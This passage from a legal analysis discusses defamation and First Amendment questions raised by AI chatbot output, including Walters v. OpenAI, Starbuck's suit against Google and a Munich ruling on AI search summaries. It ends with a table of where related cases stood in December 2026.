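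Chatbot output could still be defamatory in another case. Several of Cason's reasons would have been weaker if a reader had believed the story and cancelled a contract with Walters. She applied the usual law of defamation to the output, including its constitutional limits, but she did not have to decide whether text without a human author is speech. *Walters* therefore doesn't contradict Conway's order, although a company can cite it as an example of a court applying First Amendment rules in an AI developer's favor.

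A public figure suing for libel might cite Conway's order to argue that chatbot output isn't speech, so the plaintiff shouldn't have to prove actual malice. But Conway didn't hold that the output isn't speech. The plaintiff would also be asking a judge to treat the output as a statement under state law but not as speech under the Constitution. A judge could do that, since the two bodies of law apply different tests, but few would want to.

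The actual malice rule is hard to apply to chatbots because no person composed the false sentence. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is testing the rule in a suit over statements by Google's AI tools. Google lost its bid to end the case in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls Starbuck's theory of actual malice "sensational" and asks what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker". A chatbot's account of its maker's motives is also generated text and may be as unreliable as the statement that led to the lawsuit. Evidence that employees knew about a false statement and did nothing about it would be much stronger.

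Companies also dispute whether AI output is their own speech. In a Minnesota libel suit over one of its AI search summaries, Google said the system merely summarised the web, according to Stanger and Schneier. A Munich court rejected a similar defence in May 2026 and provisionally ordered Google to stop showing a summary that falsely accused two publishers of running scams. The German ruling has no bearing on the First Amendment, but an American company that denies its chatbot's words are its own in a libel case will find it harder to claim chatbot output as its own expression in a later case.

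### Where the cases stand

The table gives the latest step found for each case as of early December 2026.

| Case | Latest step found | Ruling on whether the output is speech |
|---|---|---|
| Florida State University, widow's suit | She opposed OpenAI's motion to dismiss in October 2026 | None found |
| Florida State University, survivor's suit | Filed by August 2026 | None found |
| *Raine* and the other cases in JCCP 5431 | Coordinated in February 2026; lawyers expected four more suits to join in October | None found |
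| Suit over Google's Gemini | Plaintiffs opposed dismissal in June 2026 | None found |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | Back in state court; request to halt new models filed in September 2026 | None found |
| Eight other states' suits against OpenAI | Filed on 14 October 2026 | None found |
| xAI's challenge in Colorado | Enforcement paused on 27 April 2026 | None found |
| xAI's challenge in Minnesota | Filed in July 2026 | None found |
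| *Walters v. OpenAI* | OpenAI won in May 2025 | Not decided; the judge applied ordinary defamation law |
| Starbuck's suit against Google | Google lost its bid to end the case in July 2026 | None found |
| Challenges to California's SB 976 | Judge refused to block the law in August 2026 | Not about chatbots; companies had not shown that their feeds are expressive |
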